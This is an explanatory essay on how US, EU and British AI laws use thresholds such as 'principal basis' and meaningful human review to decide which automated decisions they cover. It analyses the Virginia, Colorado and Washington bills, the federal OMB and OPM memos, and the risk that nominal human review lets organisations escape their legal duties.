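# "Principal basis" as a threshold for AI obligations, and when human involvement in automated decisions is meaningful

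## How AI laws decide which decisions they cover

Employers, banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to interview, whose loan to approve, which claims to pay and who qualifies for a benefit. Legislators in the United States, the European Union and Britain have written rules for such decisions. Most of these rules apply only when AI plays a large enough part in the decision, and "principal basis" is one of several phrases that legislators and officials use to set that threshold. A "principal basis" test covers decisions that rest mainly on an AI system's output, but may not cover a decision that a person reviewed or at least signed.

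Whether an AI law covers a decision depends partly on the law's wording, since the same phrase has different meanings in different laws. It can also depend on what a human reviewer actually did, which outsiders can rarely see.

### Decisions, parties and duties

A consequential decision is one with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Legislators usually define it by listing the areas it covers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lists education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Report Supplement* (2024), a side-by-side table of state bills, includes a proposed California bill that also covered electricity supply, parole and voting. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed insurance and criminal justice from its list to simplify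 the rules for businesses, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025).

The developer builds or supplies an AI system, and the deployer uses it to make decisions about people. For example, a software company that sells a credit-risk model is a developer, and a bank that uses the model to assess loan applicants is a deployer. The system gives the decision-maker an output, which may be a score, a rank, a recommendation, a classification or a summary.

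The duties these laws impose are mostly procedural. Notice means telling people that an AI system plays a part in the decision. An impact assessment is a written study of the system's purpose, the data it relies on and whom it could harm. Testing checks that the system works under realistic conditions before it is used. An explanation tells a person who got a bad result what part the AI played in it, and an appeal lets that person have a human review the case.

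Laws combine these duties differently. Under Colorado's 2026 act, whose duties begin in January 2027, a deployer must give notice beforehand and, within thirty days of an adverse outcome, describe the decision and the AI's role in it. The applicant can then ask the deployer to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, though reconsideration is required only "to the extent commercially reasonable". US federal agencies have more duties, including testing and a signed impact assessment. Langevin (2026) points out in *Who Governs Government AI?* that a system that crosses the federal threshold can still be used. Using it properly is slower and more expensive, however, which gives organisations a reason to care whether their systems cross the threshold.

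### Why a law needs a threshold

A bank can use AI in a lending decision in many ways. Its system might refuse an applicant without any employee opening the file, recommend refusal to a loan officer, produce a score that the officer reads alongside payslips and bank statements, or only summarise the application. Few people would want the same legal duties to apply to all of these uses, although each involves AI in a consequential decision.

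The risks also do not fall steadily as the human does more. Suppose a housing agency's software ranks 500 applicants and staff open only the top 50 files. The ranking determines the outcome for the other 450, even though the software made no recommendation about them.

A law with no threshold would cover a loan officer who adds up an applicant's debts in a spreadsheet or looks up an employer with a search engine. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, raised a similar objection to an early draft of California's privacy rules, which covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision. The group argued that such definitions could cover a vast range of technologies and business practices.

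Drafters can exclude ordinary software from an AI law by name, or exclude it only while it leaves the decision to a person. Colorado's 2026 act excludes calculators, databases and spell-checkers by name, along with spreadsheets that need human analysis and contain no machine learning. California's regulator chose the second approach for spreadsheets and similar tools. According to an article in the National Law Review, an earlier California draft gave the example of a business that runs a spreadsheet analysis to decide who gets promoted. California's approach seems better targeted, because a spreadsheet formula with a cut-off can reject people as finally as any machine-learning model. However, businesses have to judge for themselves whether their spreadsheets leave the decision to a person.

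Systems that summarise information are harder to classify. Colorado's act excludes those that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer, provided they produce no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. It is unclear whether this distinction will hold in practice, because a summary that omits the one fact in an applicant's favour could change the outcome as much as a low score would.

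Laws of this kind therefore sort cases by the subject of the decision and the type of technology, and then by how much the AI contributed. The coverage threshold is the degree of AI involvement at which the duties begin. The table lists the main versions of this threshold, roughly from narrowest to broadest.

| Threshold | The law's duties begin when | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated | no person takes a meaningful part in the decision | EU and British data protection law |
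| Principal basis | the output is a main ground of the decision; in some bills, only if no human reviews it | US government's rules for its own AI; Virginia's vetoed bill |
| Replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | the business acts on the output without human involvement | California's privacy rules |
| Substantial factor | the output assists the decision and could change the outcome | Colorado's 2024 law, since replaced |
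| Material influence | the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Colorado's 2026 law |
| Any use | the output is one basis for the decision, or merely assists it | some general definitions of "automated decision system" |

Even the definitions in the bottom row of the table have limits. Public.Law's *Government Code section 11546.45.5*, a copy of a California statute, covers systems whose output is used to "assist or replace" human discretion, but only where they materially affect people. It excludes calculators and databases. A definition in a collection by Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, covers any computation whose result "serves as a basis" for a decision or judgement. One of the narrower tests in the table differs from that phrase only by adding the word "principal".

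The order of the middle rows is rough, and the tests' names are a poor guide to how far each one reaches. California's "substantially replace" is very close to "solely automated", though it sounds like a matter of degree, because the California Privacy Protection Agency defined it as using the output to make a decision without human involvement. Colorado's 2026 test, "material influence", is stricter on one point than its 2024 test, "substantial factor", though its name sounds looser. The 2026 test requires that the output actually affect the outcome, whereas the 2024 test required only that it could alter the outcome.

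"Principal basis" is the least settled of the thresholds in AI laws. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* interprets the phrase in Virginia's bill to mean that the system operates without human oversight. The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025) uses nearly the same words, but an AI use can meet its test "whether there is or is not human oversight".

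### Human involvement as an exemption and as a duty

Human involvement can play two roles in these laws. It can exempt a decision from the law altogether, or it can be something an organisation must provide because the law already applies.

Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision is significant, the organisation must tell the person about it, hear any representations, provide human intervention on request and allow a challenge. The act requires none of these safeguards if someone is meaningfully involved before the decision is made. California's privacy rules have the same structure.

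The EU's AI Act treats human involvement as a duty. Article 14 of the act, which *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) reproduces, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Deployers must assign trained staff with enough authority to oversee them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not just one who is present. Appointing a capable overseer meets one of the act's requirements but does not by itself take the system outside the act. The EU has postponed these oversight duties to December 2027 for many high-risk uses, including hiring and credit.

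The British act uses human involvement in two ways. Its safeguards don't apply when a person takes part before the decision, and one of those safeguards is human intervention afterwards, at the applicant's request. Colorado's 2026 act also offers human review after an adverse outcome, but its coverage depends on how much the output influences the decision, so a deployer is not exempt simply because someone looks at the output first.

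Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw a related distinction based on a person's causal role. A person can be a gate, without whom the process yields no decision, or a switch, who can step in while the system otherwise runs by itself. They note that many readers take the European rule on solely automated decisions to require a gate. They see the AI Act's oversight duty as structurally different, in that it calls for someone prepared and able to correct the system. On their definition, a compulsory sign-off is a gate "however routine", so the presence of a gate is little evidence of the quality of the review. An employee in that position may form her own view of the case or see it only through the system's output.

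### When a reviewer removes the duties

The central difficulty is that where human involvement works as an exemption, a deployer can avoid its duties by adding a reviewer. Lawyers openly tell their clients this. According to an article in the National Law Review, a business can use decision-making technology without falling under California's definition, and so avoid the "burdensome compliance activities", if humans are involved enough.

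That advice is not improper, and the exemption is sensible in principle. If a competent person really decides, the applicant already has much of what the safeguards are meant to provide. But a careful reviewer costs far more than a careless one, and both may look the same on an organisation chart. If the review is empty, the applicant loses the legal safeguards and gets no human judgement. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that critics of the British act make this point, saying it creates incentives for "tokenistic" human involvement.

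Empty review is a problem for oversight duties too. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes the scholar Ben Green's complaint that human oversight policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". But the damage is more limited, because a deployer that provides sham oversight under the AI Act has broken one obligation and must still meet the rest. A deployer that uses sham review to claim an exemption avoids every duty that depends on the threshold, provided nobody finds out.

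Lawyers and researchers use the terms "nominal review" and "rubber-stamping" for review that exists on paper but does not test the AI output. It can happen without bad faith. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that when people must approve every decision, approval degrades into rubber-stamping as the volume rises.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It can affect people who are trying to do the job well. The same work cites early aviation research in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

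Regulators have tried to close the gap by defining what counts as human involvement. California's rules, quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, require a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Fisher Phillips warns businesses in *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* that nominal review will not exempt them from the rules.

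Human involvement is hard to prove even when it is well defined. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes it as almost impossible to prove from outside that a human actually made a decision. The exemption makes this worse because a deployer that claims it can avoid that law's duties to provide notices and explanations and to retain records, which would help an outsider tell a real review from a nominal one. An applicant who never received a notice also has little reason to ask whether a person reviewed her file.

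## How Virginia and Colorado bills defined "principal basis"

In February 2025 the Virginia legislature passed House Bill 2094, which would have required private developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to guard against discrimination. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it the next month, so no court will interpret it. Its definition of "principal basis" still matters because legislators in other states reused the bill. A 2025 Maryland bill started from Virginia's text, according to the privacy group EPIC (2025), and a 2026 bill in Washington State repeated most of the definitions word for word.

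### Virginia's chain of definitions

Almost every duty in the final text of the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) depends on whether a system is "high-risk". The Act defines a high-risk system as one "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision "autonomously", or to "be a substantial factor" in making one. A system designed to refuse loan applicants by itself meets this definition, but one that gives a loan officer a score meets it only if the score is intended to be a "substantial factor" in the decision.

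Virginia's final bill defines a substantial factor as something that an AI system generates, that can alter the outcome, and that "uses the principal basis for making a consequential decision". The last condition is garbled, since a factor cannot use a basis. The bill that Delegate Michelle Maldonado first filed, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), required the factor to *be* the principal basis, and a second sentence in the final definition still points to that meaning. If the factor must be the principal basis, the condition about altering the outcome adds almost nothing, because the main ground of a decision can nearly always alter it. Virginia kept the term "substantial factor" from Colorado's 2024 law, the model for the bill, but made the test much narrower. Colorado required only that an output assist the decision and be capable of changing it.

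The bill then defines "principal basis" as the use of a high-risk system's output to decide something "without (i) human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention or (ii) meaningful consideration" from a person. This definition concerns human participation, whereas in ordinary English the phrase describes how far a decision rests on one ground compared with the others. Suppose a loan officer considers each file carefully and chooses to give the AI score more weight than everything else in it. The score is the main ground of her decisions, but it is not their "principal basis" under the bill. If an automated process gives an AI score only a small weight beside income and rent history, and nobody reviews the result, that score still seems to fit the definition.

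The words "specifically intended" narrow the bill further, because they make coverage depend on a system's purpose rather than its use. The bill does not specify whose intention counts. If it is the developer's, a landlord could let a tool reject tenants with no human involved and still be outside the bill, as long as the vendor had sold the tool as an aid to judgement. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What's Next*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, points out that the bill never defines autonomy, so the word "autonomously" is also open to argument.

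A system that fits these definitions is still outside the bill if its purpose is one of four:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detecting patterns in decisions, or departures from them
- a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to a consequential decision

CSIS found the same four exclusions in the EU's AI Act but only two of them in Colorado's 2024 law. The exclusion for preparatory tasks could be the broadest. Software that scores prospective tenants before staff read any applications is arguably preparing an assessment, regardless of what happens to applicants with low scores. Virginia's bill also exempts 19 kinds of technology, including spreadsheets and many chatbots.

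### Two readings of "without"

The definition of "principal basis" lists two kinds of human input, involvement and meaningful consideration, joined by "or". On a narrow reading, both must be missing before an output is the principal basis, just as coffee "without milk or sugar" usually has neither. An employee who clicks "approve" on every recommendation is involved, so the system would fall outside the bill. The word "oversight" in the definition might even exempt a system whose supervisor only looks at monthly totals.

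On a broad reading, a system meets the definition if either of the numbered items is absent. The employee who clicks "approve" is involved but gives the output no meaningful consideration, so the bill still applies. The system falls outside the bill only if a reviewer meaningfully considers the output.

Courts often prefer a reading that gives every phrase an effect, but either reading here makes some words redundant. Nobody can give an output meaningful consideration without being involved, so a decision that lacks human involvement also lacks human consideration. The words about meaningful consideration are therefore redundant if both must be missing, and the words about involvement are redundant if the absence of either is enough.

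Other parts of the bill favour the broad reading. Developers had to document how an individual should monitor a system while it is a substantial factor in a decision. Under the narrow reading, such monitoring would be impossible, because it would count as human oversight and the output would stop being a substantial factor. The bill also separately exempts certain AI health-care recommendations that a provider must take action to implement. That exemption would hardly be necessary if any human intervention were enough to stop an output from being a substantial factor. Under the bill's closing section, courts are to construe consumers' protections broadly and exemptions narrowly.

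These arguments are not conclusive, because drafters often add exemptions as a precaution, and a definition is not strictly a protection or an exemption. The broad reading seems better overall, but the narrow one is plausible enough for a company to adopt in good faith.

Law firms described the bill's reach differently in their summaries for clients. Greenberg Traurig's alert gave the narrow reading when it explained the definition, but elsewhere referred to systems that operate "without meaningful human oversight", which fits the broad reading. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Virginia's Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line* describes use of the output "without human involvement or meaningful consideration by a human", which keeps the ambiguity. Ogletree Deakins told employers that the bill applied to systems that "significantly influence" decisions, which would include many systems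 with attentive reviewers. An employer whose recruiters approve AI rankings could have reached a different conclusion about whether the bill applied depending on which summary it read.

### A definition that depends on itself

The definitions are also circular. Whether a scoring tool is high-risk depends on whether it is intended to be a substantial factor in a decision, which depends on whether its score is the principal basis of that decision. But "principal basis" means the use of an output of a *high-risk* system, so a company must already know whether the tool is high-risk to apply the definition.

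The circular definition affects every system except one designed to decide alone, which is high-risk without any reference to principal basis. Read literally, the bill might therefore cover only fully autonomous systems, and the words "or be a substantial factor" would have no effect. A court would probably avoid that result by disregarding "high-risk" in the definition of "principal basis". The text gives some support for this reading, since the second sentence on substantial factors refers to any use of "an artificial intelligence system", without "high-risk". But a company that wanted to be outside the bill could argue for the literal reading.

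### The self-classification objection

The advocacy and product-testing organisation Consumer Reports (2025) opposed Virginia's bill unless senators amended it, objecting that "specifically intended" would let a developer avoid the law by marketing its tool as "assisting" in decisions. Maryland's bill used the same phrase, and Consumer Reports warned in *SB 936 Favorable With Ammendments* (2025) that a developer could avoid that law by adding "only to be used with human supervision" to its documentation. A court might look past such a label to how the product works, but Virginia's definition did not require it to.

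The objection about deployers is harder to answer. Consumer Reports argued that companies could evade the law "so long as they can justify to themselves" that AI was not the principal basis of a decision. A company that reached this conclusion would also escape the disclosure duties, so the attorney general, the bill's only enforcer, would be unlikely to notice if the conclusion was mistaken or self-serving. Consumer Reports pointed to New York City's hiring law, where researchers partly blamed similar wording for very low compliance.

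The bill's enforcement provisions made this problem worse. The attorney general could demand information only with reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law. Companies that relied on one of the bill's listed exemptions had to prove that they qualified, but a company that denied having a high-risk system under the bill's definitions did not have to prove it. A company caught violating the law might get 45 days to correct the violation. Otherwise it faced a penalty of up to $1,000, or up to $10,000 if the violation was wilful. Because each violation counted separately, a large deployer that wrongly concluded its system was not high-risk could still have owed a great deal.

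In a joint letter to Virginia's senators, EPIC (2025) and the Consumer Federation of America also asked them to fix the definitions of "high-risk" and "substantial factor". They wanted the bill to protect workers too, since its definition of "consumer" excluded anyone acting in an employment context. EPIC's *Maryland S.B. 936 Regulating High-Risk AI* likewise criticizes the Maryland bill, which was modelled on Virginia's, for leaving companies "too much discretion" to decide whether the law covered them.

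Consumer Reports proposed that the bill cover any system that makes a consequential decision "when deployed" or is a substantial factor in one. It also proposed restoring Colorado's definition of "substantial factor" and removing the four exclusions. The words "when deployed" would have closed the marketing loophole, because actual use would count. With Colorado's definition, whether the law applied would no longer have depended on a reviewer's presence. Companies would still have had to judge for themselves whether an output "assists" a decision. But a company would find it much harder to argue that a score its staff read every day does not assist them than to argue that it is not their principal basis.

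### Supporters, industry and the veto

The bill's supporters mostly defended it as a compromise. Andrews's *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* quotes Maldonado telling a committee that every stakeholder "got something out of this bill" and that none got everything. The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit, argued that the bill made clear to industry how to comply by naming recognised risk-management standards. Representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia supported the amended version. These are reasonable points about the duties of covered companies, but they do not answer the objection that companies could decide the bill did not cover them.

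Other business groups opposed the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked the governor for a veto, arguing that lawmakers should rely on existing laws first and that nobody had properly analysed the effect on smaller businesses. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued that it is often hard to tell whether discrimination comes from a system's training data or from the human who approves its decision. This is a fair point about evidence, but it applies most to decisions that people and AI make together, and on the narrow reading the bill would not have required impact assessments for many of those.

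The Senate passed the bill 21 to 19, and the House passed it 51 to 47. Youngkin vetoed it on March 24, 2025, and the House sustained the veto on April 2, according to the bill tracker Plural (2025). In his statement, quoted in Steptoe's *Virginia High-Risk AI Bill Vetoed*, he called the framework "burdensome" and said it "stifles progress". He also argued that many existing laws already protect consumers. StateScoop's *Virginia Governor Youngkin vetoes AI discrimination bill* adds that he cited his 2024 executive order on AI in the state's executive branch.

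Michelle Dunkin of the law firm Jackson Lewis put compliance costs for AI developers at nearly $30 million in a summary of the veto, which the blogger Dissent (2025) reposted in *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill*. Any such estimate depends on how many systems the bill covers, which its definitions left unclear. On the narrow reading, many deployers could have avoided most of their own costs by adding a human reviewer.

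Virginia's bill still faced business opposition despite its high threshold. Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting "algorithmic discrimination"* (2025) notes that observers saw the bill as friendlier to business than Colorado's law, but the governor still found it too burdensome. The consumer advocacy group EPIC welcomed the veto in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), which describes the bill as "almost meaningless in practice".

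### Colorado's Senate Bill 25-318

A month after the veto, Colorado's Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, introduced Senate Bill 25-318 to revise the state's 2024 law before it took effect. The bill, *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, still uses "substantial factor" to determine which systems are high-risk. It uses "principal basis" as a second, higher threshold for some of a deployer's duties: running a risk-management programme, completing impact assessments, letting people correct wrong data, and hearing appeals.

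Colorado's bill was better drafted than Virginia's. It defined "principal basis" as using an output to make a consequential decision "without meaningful human involvement", which avoided the ambiguous "or" in Virginia's definition. Meaningful involvement required a person to give the available data meaningful consideration and to have authority to change or influence the outcome. The definition was not circular, because "high-risk" depended on the older substantial-factor test. The exclusion for narrow procedural tasks was also safer than Virginia's, because it did not apply if the technology was in fact a substantial factor when deployed.

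The table compares the definitions. For Colorado, "covered" refers only to the duties that depended on "principal basis".

| What a person does before the decision | Virginia, narrow reading | Virginia, broad reading | Colorado's SB 25-318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the output | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An employee approves it without considering it | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
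| An employee considers it carefully but has no power to affect the result | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| An employee considers it carefully and can change the result | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The two-level design also partly answered the self-classification objection. A deployer that thought its reviewers were good enough could skip the impact assessment, but it generally still had to give notices. Before the decision, it had to describe the roles of the system and of any people involved, and after an adverse decision, it had to explain how far the system had contributed. A company could overstate what its reviewers did, but the attorney general would have had a written claim to check. The main gap was in hiring, where employers that met certain conditions did not have to send the explanation after a rejection.

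Ruthie Barko of TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that "substantial factor" was still too vague. Her members had hoped to limit the term to decisions made without human review, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*. That change would have exempted any decision that a person reviewed from the notices as well as the assessments, bringing the bill close to Virginia's test. Labour groups thought the bill had already conceded a great deal. Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, a union federation, told senators that industry had got "90% of what they wanted", as The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. She added that workers and consumers do not know when companies are using AI on them, because the companies will not tell them.

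Rodriguez moved to postpone the bill indefinitely on May 5, 2025, a week after introducing it, and the committee agreed 5–2. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) shows that the Colorado Technology Association opposed the bill, TechNet and the state's bankers asked for amendments, and the AFL-CIO was neutral. Colorado replaced its 2024 law a year later, but the new law uses a "materially influence" test, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) explains.

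### Washington's 2026 bill

Washington State's House Bill 2157 reused Virginia's definition in 2026. The committee's version, the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2157* (2026), makes one useful change by repeating "without" before "meaningful consideration", where Virginia's definition uses the word only once. This settles the question in favour of the broad reading, so a deployer could not have escaped the law by having a person rubber-stamp decisions. The other problems remained, including "specifically intended", the four exclusions, the factor that "uses" a basis and the circular definition.

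CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, testified against the original bill in January, partly because of its "vague definitions". Consumer groups that fought Virginia's bill had a similar complaint. A House committee approved the substitute later that month over a minority's objection. The bill left the Rules Committee for a second reading in the House on February 13. Six days later it went back to the committee and into the "X" file, for bills that will not advance, according to LegiScan's *Regulating high-risk artificial intelligence system development, deployment, and use* (2026). Broad AI bills also lost ground in other states that year. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that lawmakers turned to narrower rules for specific products and uses.

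## How the US government applies the test to its own AI

Federal agencies have applied a "principal basis" test to their own AI since 2024, so there is a public record of how officials interpret the phrase. The state bills produced no such record because none became law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate, introduced the federal test in memo M-24-10 and kept it in M-25-21, which replaced that memo in April 2025.

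### The wording of the two memos

OMB's *AI in Government Memo draft for public review* (2023) would have covered AI whose output served as "a basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or opportunities. The final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024), requires "a principal basis". This narrowed the test, since an output can contribute to a decision without being one of its main grounds. However, OMB did not explain how important an output has to be to count as a principal basis.

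M-24-10 had separate labels for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects safety. The following year, OMB's director merged them into one label, "high-impact AI". *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) defines a use as high-impact if an agency relies on the AI's output as a principal basis for a decision or action that has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, health and safety, and access to jobs, housing, credit, education and government services.

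Under the 2025 memo, unlike Virginia's bill, an AI tool can count as high-impact even when a person oversees the decision. A federal agency therefore cannot argue that a tool is exempt simply because an employee checks its output.

But the memo describes a high-impact finding in such cases only as "possible". One of its footnotes adds that AI can play a part in a sensitive decision without meeting the definition, if its output does not actually serve as a principal basis. So human review does not by itself exempt a tool, but an agency can still cite that review as evidence that the output played a minor role.

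### The presumption and how an agency rebuts it

M-25-21 lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including pre-employment screening, medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, immigration risk assessments and decisions about eligibility for benefits. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing if it thinks a tool in one of these categories does not meet the definition. In 2025, OMB made rebuttal easier and dropped two duties that had mattered to the people affected.

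| Rule | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What raises the presumption | AI that would "control or significantly influence" a listed activity | AI in a listed category that serves as a principal basis for a decision or action |
| Who can rebut it | Only the agency's chief AI officer | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer |
| What the rebuttal requires | A documented risk assessment of that system in its context | Written documentation that the use does not meet the definition |
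| When OMB sees it | Within 30 days | On request |
| Notice to people who receive an adverse decision | Required for AI that affects rights | Not among the minimum practices |
| Choice of a human alternative | Required for AI that affects rights, where practicable | Not among the minimum practices |

Read literally, the new wording of the presumption applies only to AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision, which is the point agencies tend to dispute. It would then presume only that the decision is significant. In practice, agencies have read it less literally, labeling a tool "presumed high-impact" because of its subject and then arguing that its output is not a principal basis.

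A high-impact use must meet seven minimum practices. The agency must test the tool before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance, train operators and provide suitable human oversight. It must also offer affected people a human review and an appeal where appropriate, and let users and the public give feedback. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using the tool. A successful rebuttal removes all seven requirements, but the agency must still list the use in its inventory.

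Agencies can avoid these duties in two ways besides rebuttal. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a required practice if following it would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations.

### "A" principal basis and "the" principal basis

Both memos refer to "a" principal basis, which suggests that a decision can have more than one. "Principal" would then mean important rather than predominant, since only one ground can be predominant. For example, if a lender refused a loan because of both a low credit score and an unstable income, each would be a principal basis of the refusal, even if one weighed somewhat more.

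Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, an analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) 2024 inventory, reads the phrase as requiring only that an output be an important factor in the decision. The text supports that reading, and DHS has classified at least one tool consistently with it. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which is part of DHS, used a "Hurricane Score" to estimate whether people in its monitoring programmes would stop complying. Officers could consider the score "along with many other factors", according to the inventory entry quoted by Hendrix (2026) in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, but DHS still labelled it high-impact.

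People who discuss the test often write "the principal basis" instead of "a principal basis", which suggests a much higher bar. An official who asks whether the AI was *the* main reason for a decision will exempt most tools that support human judgement, because the official's own view will usually seem more important.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks "principal basis" is a poor test in any form. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes her saying that it "can be really hard to tell" whether an output is a principal basis, because AI usually informs a person within a larger process. She finds it much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test is close to the one in OMB's original draft. It would be simpler to apply but would impose the full set of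 duties on tools that barely affect the outcome.

### OPM's test: what supplies the justification

The most detailed official interpretation came from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which is responsible for federal hiring policy. In August 2026, its director sent agencies a memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), that encouraged them to use AI in hiring and explained at length when a hiring tool is not high-impact. The memo gives OPM's views, developed in consultation with OMB. Agencies remain responsible for their own determinations, and M-25-21 prevails if the two memos conflict.

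An agency first checks whether the tool falls into a category presumed to be high-impact, such as tools that screen, score or recommend applicants. It then decides whether the output is a principal basis for the decision. Kupor calls this test "functional, not formal" because the agency must identify what actually supplies the justification for the decision. If an official independently reviews the supporting material, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work, her review supplies the justification, and the output is generally not a principal basis. If she only ratifies the output, the justification comes from the AI, and the tool is high-impact even though she signed the decision. Finally, the agency considers other conditions, such as whether the source documents remain available to her.

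The memo applies this reasoning to common uses:

- **Résumé screening.** The AI may find, extract and summarise evidence that an applicant meets the minimum qualifications. The use is typically not high-impact if an official reviews the whole application package, makes the determination herself and justifies it from the underlying record. The agency should also check the tool's accuracy by sampling, with particular attention to results that would remove an applicant.
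- **Recommendations.** The official's independent conclusion must be in the file, with a rationale that cites specific application material. If her rationale for a rejection merely restates the AI's, without checking it against the application, the use is high-impact.
- **Scoring and ranking.** An AI score can escape the label if an official can trace it to the agency's adopted scoring plan and the applicant's own answers, confirm that the plan yields that score, and certify the result. If nobody can review how the tool reached the score, it is likely to be a principal basis whether or not an official certifies it.

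This is a clear improvement on asking whether a human took part, because it treats nominal review as no review and directs attention to the documents the official used. An agency that faithfully followed the résumé-screening conditions would give applicants much of what the minimum practices are meant to provide.

However, OPM's general rule does not quite fit the definition it interprets. Suppose an official reads an application in full and finds it borderline. She rejects the applicant partly because of her own reading and partly because an AI tool gave him a low score. Her judgement is a principal basis of the rejection, but the score seems to be one too, since she might have advanced him without it. M-25-21 requires only that the output be *a* principal basis, so the tool should be high-impact. OPM's rule suggests that it is not, because the rule treats the official's independent review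 as replacing the output as the basis for the decision.

The memo partly addresses this with the condition that the official "would reach the same result on review of the source documents ...", which the borderline rejection may fail. But an official who has already seen the score cannot be sure what she would have decided without it, and the memo does not call for agencies to test this, for instance by having officials decide some cases before they see the output. The official may also rely on the AI's summary along with the rest of the package, so the summary can still be one of the reasons for her decision.

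A second difficulty is that an official can justify a decision without having made it independently. Most applications contain something that would support a rejection, so an official who simply trusted the AI could find a reason afterwards and cite it. Kupor's rule against restating the AI's rationale helps, but some of these tools generate rationales. If those rationales cite the application, an official could reword one, and the file would look like independent work.

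The reasoning seems weakest for scoring. OPM argues that when a score follows from the adopted plan, the plan and the applicant's answers justify it. This is convincing if the plan awards five points for a particular licence and the AI checks whether the applicant has one, but less so if the AI judges the quality of a written answer, because the plan may allow several scores. The official can confirm that the score is reasonable, but the applicant's place in the ranking still depends on which of those scores the AI chose. The memo also allows the official to review "in summary form" how the score was derived, which makes a poor choice harder to notice.

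OPM wants agencies to hire within 80 days on average and recommends AI partly for speed. But if officials really review the entire package for every applicant, AI will save less time than agencies may hope. Managers under pressure to hire quickly will have a reason to accept lighter review while keeping the exemption that depends on full review. Kupor's model text for agencies partly addresses this by requiring an agency to revisit its determination if audits show that the review controls "are not functioning as documented".

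### The 2025 inventory

Most agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, which shows how often they apply the high-impact label, although the 2025 edition predates OPM's memo. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's own data file, contains 3,611 uses. Agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact. Another 110 were "presumed high-impact", but agencies determined that they were not. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives the same figures for total and high-impact uses, and FedScoop also reports the figure of 110.

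The totals do not measure how much AI the government was running. AI Analytics counts only 1,040 uses as deployed, and 1,479 were still in development or acquisition. The inventory also leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies report collectively on 20 common office uses, such as drafting documents and summarising reports, unless a particular use was high-impact.

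High-impact uses fell as a share of the inventory between 2024 and 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compares 351 uses with the earlier rights or safety labels in 2024, or 16.5% of the total, with 445 high-impact uses in 2025, or 12.3%. Much of the fall could reflect growth in low-risk uses rather than a stricter test. For example, NASA's inventory grew from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it started to include research projects. Brookings contrasts the 2025 standard with a 2024 one that covered AI able to "control or significantly influence" outcomes, but those words only triggered the presumption in M-24-10, whose definitions already required a principal basis.

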